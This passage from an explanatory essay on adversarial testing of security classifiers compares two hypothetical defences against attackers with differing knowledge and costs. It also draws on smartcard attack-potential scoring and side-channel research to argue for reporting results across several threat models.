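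The company may have little idea what $q$ is, but wrongly choosing B could do much more harm than wrongly choosing A. If every successful attack does equal harm, choosing A raises the attack success rate by at most 5 percentage points compared with B, while choosing B can raise it by 60 compared with A.

### When attackers respond

These calculations treat $q$ as fixed, but attackers choose their methods, and the defence affects what they choose. Switching from a common attack to a full-knowledge one raises the success rate by 87 percentage points under B, compared with only 22 under A.

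If a success is worth $100 to the attacker, switching pays when it adds less than $87 to the cost of an attempt under B, or less than $22 under A.

| Extra cost per attempt | Success rate under A | Success rate under B |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $22 | 30% (attackers switch) | 90% (attackers switch) |
| $22 to $87 | 8% (attackers don't switch) | 90% (attackers switch) |
| More than $87 | 8% (attackers don't switch) | 3% (attackers don't switch) |

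B is therefore the better choice only if the extra cost is more than 87% of what a success is worth.

Past attack frequencies can lead an analyst to the opposite choice. If the extra cost is $50 and the company already uses A, its logs will contain no full-knowledge attacks, because none would be profitable. An analyst who therefore sets $q$ to zero will recommend B, but the logs accurately record only how attackers behave against A. Once the company installs B, attackers switch to full-knowledge attacks, and their success rate rises from 8% to 90%.

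Real attackers' costs vary, so the change would be less abrupt. If their extra costs are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, 2.2% of them use full knowledge against A. That share is well below the 7.7% threshold, so B still looks better. But the share rises to 8.7% against B, and 10.6% of all attempts succeed, compared with 8.5% against A.

Much of the extra cost may also be upfront. Suppose it takes $50,000 to extract the model and build an attack tool, and almost nothing to reuse the tool. At $100 per success, the attacker recovers the $50,000 after 575 attempts against B or about 2,270 against A. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per delivered message would have to send B about 57 million messages to break even before the filter changed. A gang hoping for a $1 million ransom from one company would pay the $50,000 to attack either defence, because even the 22 extra percentage points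 against A are worth $220,000. That company should compare 30% with 90%, whatever its logs contain.

The attacker's gain and the defender's loss need separate estimates. Apruzzese and colleagues warn against treating security as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. If a ransomware victim refuses to pay and rebuilds its systems, the attacker earns nothing but the victim still bears the damage. A defender who follows the worst-loss rule prepares for the most damaging attack, even though a criminal will choose the most profitable one.

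### False alarms when attacks are rare

Hardening often causes more false alarms, which can reverse the choice. Suppose A wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless files and B flags 0.1%. The company scans a million files a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a fifth of the attacks use full knowledge. A stops about eight more attacks a day than B, but also raises about 4,000 more false alarms, or 500 for each extra attack stopped. The extra false alarms may be worth accepting if the attacks are ransomware, but not if they are spam.

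Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, explain why people misjudge false alarm rates that look small. If a share $p$ of inputs are attacks, the detection rate is $P_D$ and the false alarm rate is $P_{FA}$, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{p\,P_D}{p\,P_D + (1-p)\,P_{FA}}$$

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack. If a detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless inputs, only 1% of its alarms are real. In the example above, 1.7% of A's alarms are real, compared with 7.4% of B's. Analysts who find one attack in every 58 alarms may stop checking carefully, which would eliminate the benefit of hardening. Cárdenas and Baras recommend plotting the detection rate against the share of alarms that are false, with a separate curve for each plausible attack frequency.

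They also show how to apply the worst-loss rule when the attacker controls how often attacks occur. In their example, the attacker can't disguise an attack, and the detector catches 75% of attacks but also flags half of all harmless events. The operator's safest policy is to investigate nothing with probability 1/5 and otherwise to investigate whenever there is an alarm. This gives an error rate of 40% at any attack frequency.

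That guarantee requires no attack statistics, but it can mean accepting many more errors than necessary. If only 1% of events are attacks, an operator who never investigates makes errors just 1% of the time. The example also counts both kinds of error equally and assumes that the attacker wants to cause as many as possible. Cárdenas and Baras acknowledge that some attackers only want to avoid detection.

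### A grid based on costs

Apruzzese and colleagues propose a rougher method that needs no exact figures. The tester works through three questions in order, using the answer to each to help answer the next.

| Question | Most serious case | Mixed case | Least serious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will someone launch this attack? | High benefit, low cost: very likely | Likely | Low benefit, high cost: unlikely |
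| How large is the risk? | High likelihood, high damage: high | Mild | Low likelihood, low damage: low |
| Is a countermeasure worthwhile? | High risk, low cost: yes | Maybe | Low risk, high cost: no |

The cost of an attack should include human labour, which researchers often leave out. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating it from the time someone needs to write the attack's code, though they admit this is imperfect. They also point out that nobody will bother with an attack that a simple rule can stop.

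The grid helps rule out attacks that take a lot of resources and do little damage. It helps less in close cases, because two of the four combinations at the last step lead to "maybe". It can also hide how attackers respond, because the benefit of an attack depends on the defence. For the company choosing between A and B, full knowledge gives the attacker a large benefit under B and a much smaller one under A, so the company should fill in the grid separately for each defence.

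### How smartcard evaluators score knowledge

Smartcard certification uses a finer scale, in which knowledge of the target is one of several factors. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets out the scale in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The point values here come from the February 2025 draft of the second version. The document's web page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final second version dated 16 December 2025.

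Evaluators score each attack twice, once for finding it and writing instructions for it, and once for repeating it on another card by following those instructions. Harder attacks get more points. The table scores a hypothetical attack that requires "sensitive" design information, meaning information available only to particular teams at the developer.

| Cost | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
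|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Sensitive: 4 | Only the instructions: 0 |
| Cards needed | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

Test cards that have their protections switched off or contain secrets known to the tester carry a further cost, which is not needed here.

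The combined score is 24. If this is the easiest attack on the card, the card's resistance is "enhanced-basic", which covers scores from 21 to 24. Publishing the design information would lower the score to 20 and the rating to "basic". Restricting the information further, to the "critical" level, would raise the score to 26 and the rating to "moderate". Secrecy can therefore improve a rating, as can anything else that makes the attack harder.

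Several of ENISA's rules for scoring attacks on cards would also suit classifiers. For example, if finding an attack exposes a master key shared by all the cards, repeating the attack normally earns no points. The weights of an antivirus model are a similar shared secret. Once someone has used them to find text that gets malware past the model, the next attacker only has to copy the text. Anyone scoring attacks on a classifier should therefore report the points for finding the attack and the points for repeating it separately, even though ENISA adds them together for cards.

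ENISA also judges how long an attack may take by how long its result stays useful. A week-long attack is impractical if the card holds only its own keys and the operator cancels them within days of a reported loss. If the whole system shares the keys, even a year-long attack may be worthwhile. For a classifier, the equivalent limit is the time until the operator deploys a replacement that defeats the old attacks.

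Points can't replace the extra cost in the earlier calculation because they aren't dollars or probabilities. They also go out of date. ENISA expects to revise its equipment ratings as tools become cheaper and easier to obtain, and AI agents could similarly reduce the expertise and time needed to attack classifiers.

### The case for testing in the open

Some researchers who study side-channel attacks on smartcards and similar devices think that rewarding secrecy does harm. These attacks recover a chip's secret key from physical measurements such as its power consumption.

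*Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations* (Bronchain and Standaert, 2020) describes an attack on a protected version of the AES cipher that the French security agency ANSSI had published for research. The code hid secret values using random numbers and shuffled the order of its operations. In a preliminary test with up to 100,000 measurements, ANSSI found no sign that the measurements depended on secret data.

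Because Bronchain and Standaert could read the code, they could attack each protection separately. They worked out one of the random numbers from a single measurement, and they determined the shuffled order with 98% accuracy. They then recovered the full key from fewer than 2,000 measurements. A neural network failed when it had to learn how the protections worked by itself, even though they showed it which parts of the measurements to examine. But a network helped produce their best attack once they had separated the protections by hand.

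They conclude that closed evaluations can greatly overstate security. In their view, secrecy delays some attacks only by the time needed to reverse engineer one implementation, and it weakens security in the long run. They object that certification still favours closed designs, because publishing a design can lower its rating, as in the invented example above.

In *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues report a difference of more than a factor of 50 between the preliminary test and the full attack. Some of that difference comes from better technique rather than from knowing the code. Knowing the code mattered much less in their second case, an unprotected implementation of elliptic-curve cryptography, because an attacker could guess many of the operations from the mathematics and still mount a strong attack. Evaluators therefore have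 to measure how much secrecy helps for each product.

heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's security agency apparently had a side-channel flaw that could reveal the secret used for digital signatures. The agency had to recertify them with updated software. This shows that certification can miss a serious attack, but it doesn't show that an open evaluation would have found it.

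The side-channel researchers make a strong case for giving testers full access, but secrecy may still deserve points. A tester can find the worst attack with full access and then estimate how hard it would be for someone without that access. ENISA's rules for special test cards take roughly this approach. The laboratory scores the attack both with and without the cards and normally uses the lower score.

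Azouaoui and colleagues call a more general version of this a "backwards" evaluation. The tester starts with an attacker who knows the implementation, controls the inputs and can switch off protections if the device allows it. The tester then gradually removes these advantages and estimates how much harder the attack becomes. Azouaoui and colleagues prefer this starting point because people disagree about what the best practical attacker can do, and because that changes over time.

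The method suits classifiers well, but the analogy with smartcards is limited because an attack on a classifier may work on only some files, whereas a recovered key gives the attacker everything it protects.

### Three deployments

The choice of main attacker depends on who can obtain the model, how quickly its owner can replace it, how much a successful attack is worth, whether the attackers want many victims or one, and how much hardening costs. The table applies these factors to three typical systems.

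| Factor | Antivirus model on users' machines | Spam filter on a server | Slowly updated industrial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Anyone can install it | Outsiders see little beyond whether a message arrives | Hard to reach, but staff and suppliers may have copies |
| Updates | Frequent, though old attacks may still work | Frequent | Every few years |
| Harm per success | Often high | Usually very low | Possibly very high |
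| Attackers | Mass and targeted | Mostly mass | Mostly targeted |
| Cost of hardening | False alarms on many machines | Lost legitimate mail | Unnecessary shutdowns |
| Main attacker to test | Full knowledge | Surrogates and limited queries | Full knowledge |

The antivirus vendor should assume that attackers have the model from the day of release. One bypass may work on every customer's machine, so an attacker can spread the cost of developing it over many victims. The main counterargument, from Sophos, is that analysts would block a mass attack within hours. If they blocked the $50,000 attack after 200 attempts, the attacker would gain only $17,400 from it, even against B. But the attacker could use the same copy of the model to develop another bypass, so the vendor shouldn't rely on blocking attacks quickly.

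Fast blocking also does little against an attacker who tries to stay unnoticed, so the vendor needs a full-knowledge test for that case. The vendor should separately measure how quickly it can block an attack that spreads.

For a spam filter, the main test should use an attacker who knows the design but not the weights, can train surrogates, and has to send queries through ordinary accounts. The test should cover the whole system because layers other than the classifier may stop much of the spam. At Facebook, for example, an account that one layer flags as suspicious may get a lower posting limit from another. The system may remove a post, show a CAPTCHA or wait before acting, so an attacker may get different responses to the same post.

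Missing an occasional spam message does little harm, but missing a fraudulent invoice sent to one company's finance department could be expensive. If the same filter has to stop such messages, its owner should test it on them separately, assuming a better-informed attacker. An occasional white-box test is also worthwhile because it shows how much damage could result if the filter's details leaked.

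**Industrial detector.** Suppose a factory uses a classifier to look for tampering in its sensor readings and replaces it every ten years. Outsiders can't query it, but the yearly chances guessed earlier, 5% for configuration mistakes and 3% for theft, would give a 56% chance of a leak over ten years. A patient attacker could spend a year preparing an attack and still have time to use it. The full-knowledge result should therefore guide the design, even if the factory has never recorded such an attack.

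False alarms may prevent the factory from simply making the detector stricter. Cárdenas and Baras advise designers to state what counts as one decision. This matters here because, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that decides every second raises about 86 false alarms a day, while one that decides every hour raises about one every six weeks. If the full-knowledge test goes badly, the factory may do better to install a mechanical cut-off that works whether or not the detector raises an alarm.

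### Reporting several attackers together

A single success rate leaves out most of the information needed for these choices. The table adds two intermediate attackers to the earlier example. The results are again invented, and each row covers every method available to that attacker.

| What the attacker has | Succeeds against A | Succeeds against B | Cost of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tricks | 8% | 3% | Almost nothing |
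| Surrogate models | 14% | 25% | $2,000 |
| Surrogates and 1,000 queries | 18% | 40% | $5,000 |
| Full knowledge | 30% | 90% | $50,000 |

The complete table shows that B already does worse against an attacker who spends $2,000 on surrogates. That attacker earns $100 per success and spends almost nothing extra per attempt, so they recover the $2,000 after 91 attempts. With only the top and bottom rows, the company might have chosen B, believing that it fails only against someone willing to spend $50,000.

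Failed attacks belong in the table too. Apruzzese and colleagues praise the evaluation of FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from network traffic. Its designers began with attackers who didn't know it existed, then gave them more knowledge and capabilities. The unaware attackers failed, but Apruzzese and colleagues consider such results useful because simple attacks are more likely in practice. A company can use these results to assess the system against the attackers it expects to face this year, but not to claim that the system is secure.

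Besides the details of each threat model, the report should give the false alarm rate during the test and the cost of repeating each attack. It should also name the row the company based its decision on and the events that would require a new decision. For example, if the company chose B because it believed good surrogates were too expensive to build, it should reconsider as soon as someone publishes a similar model.
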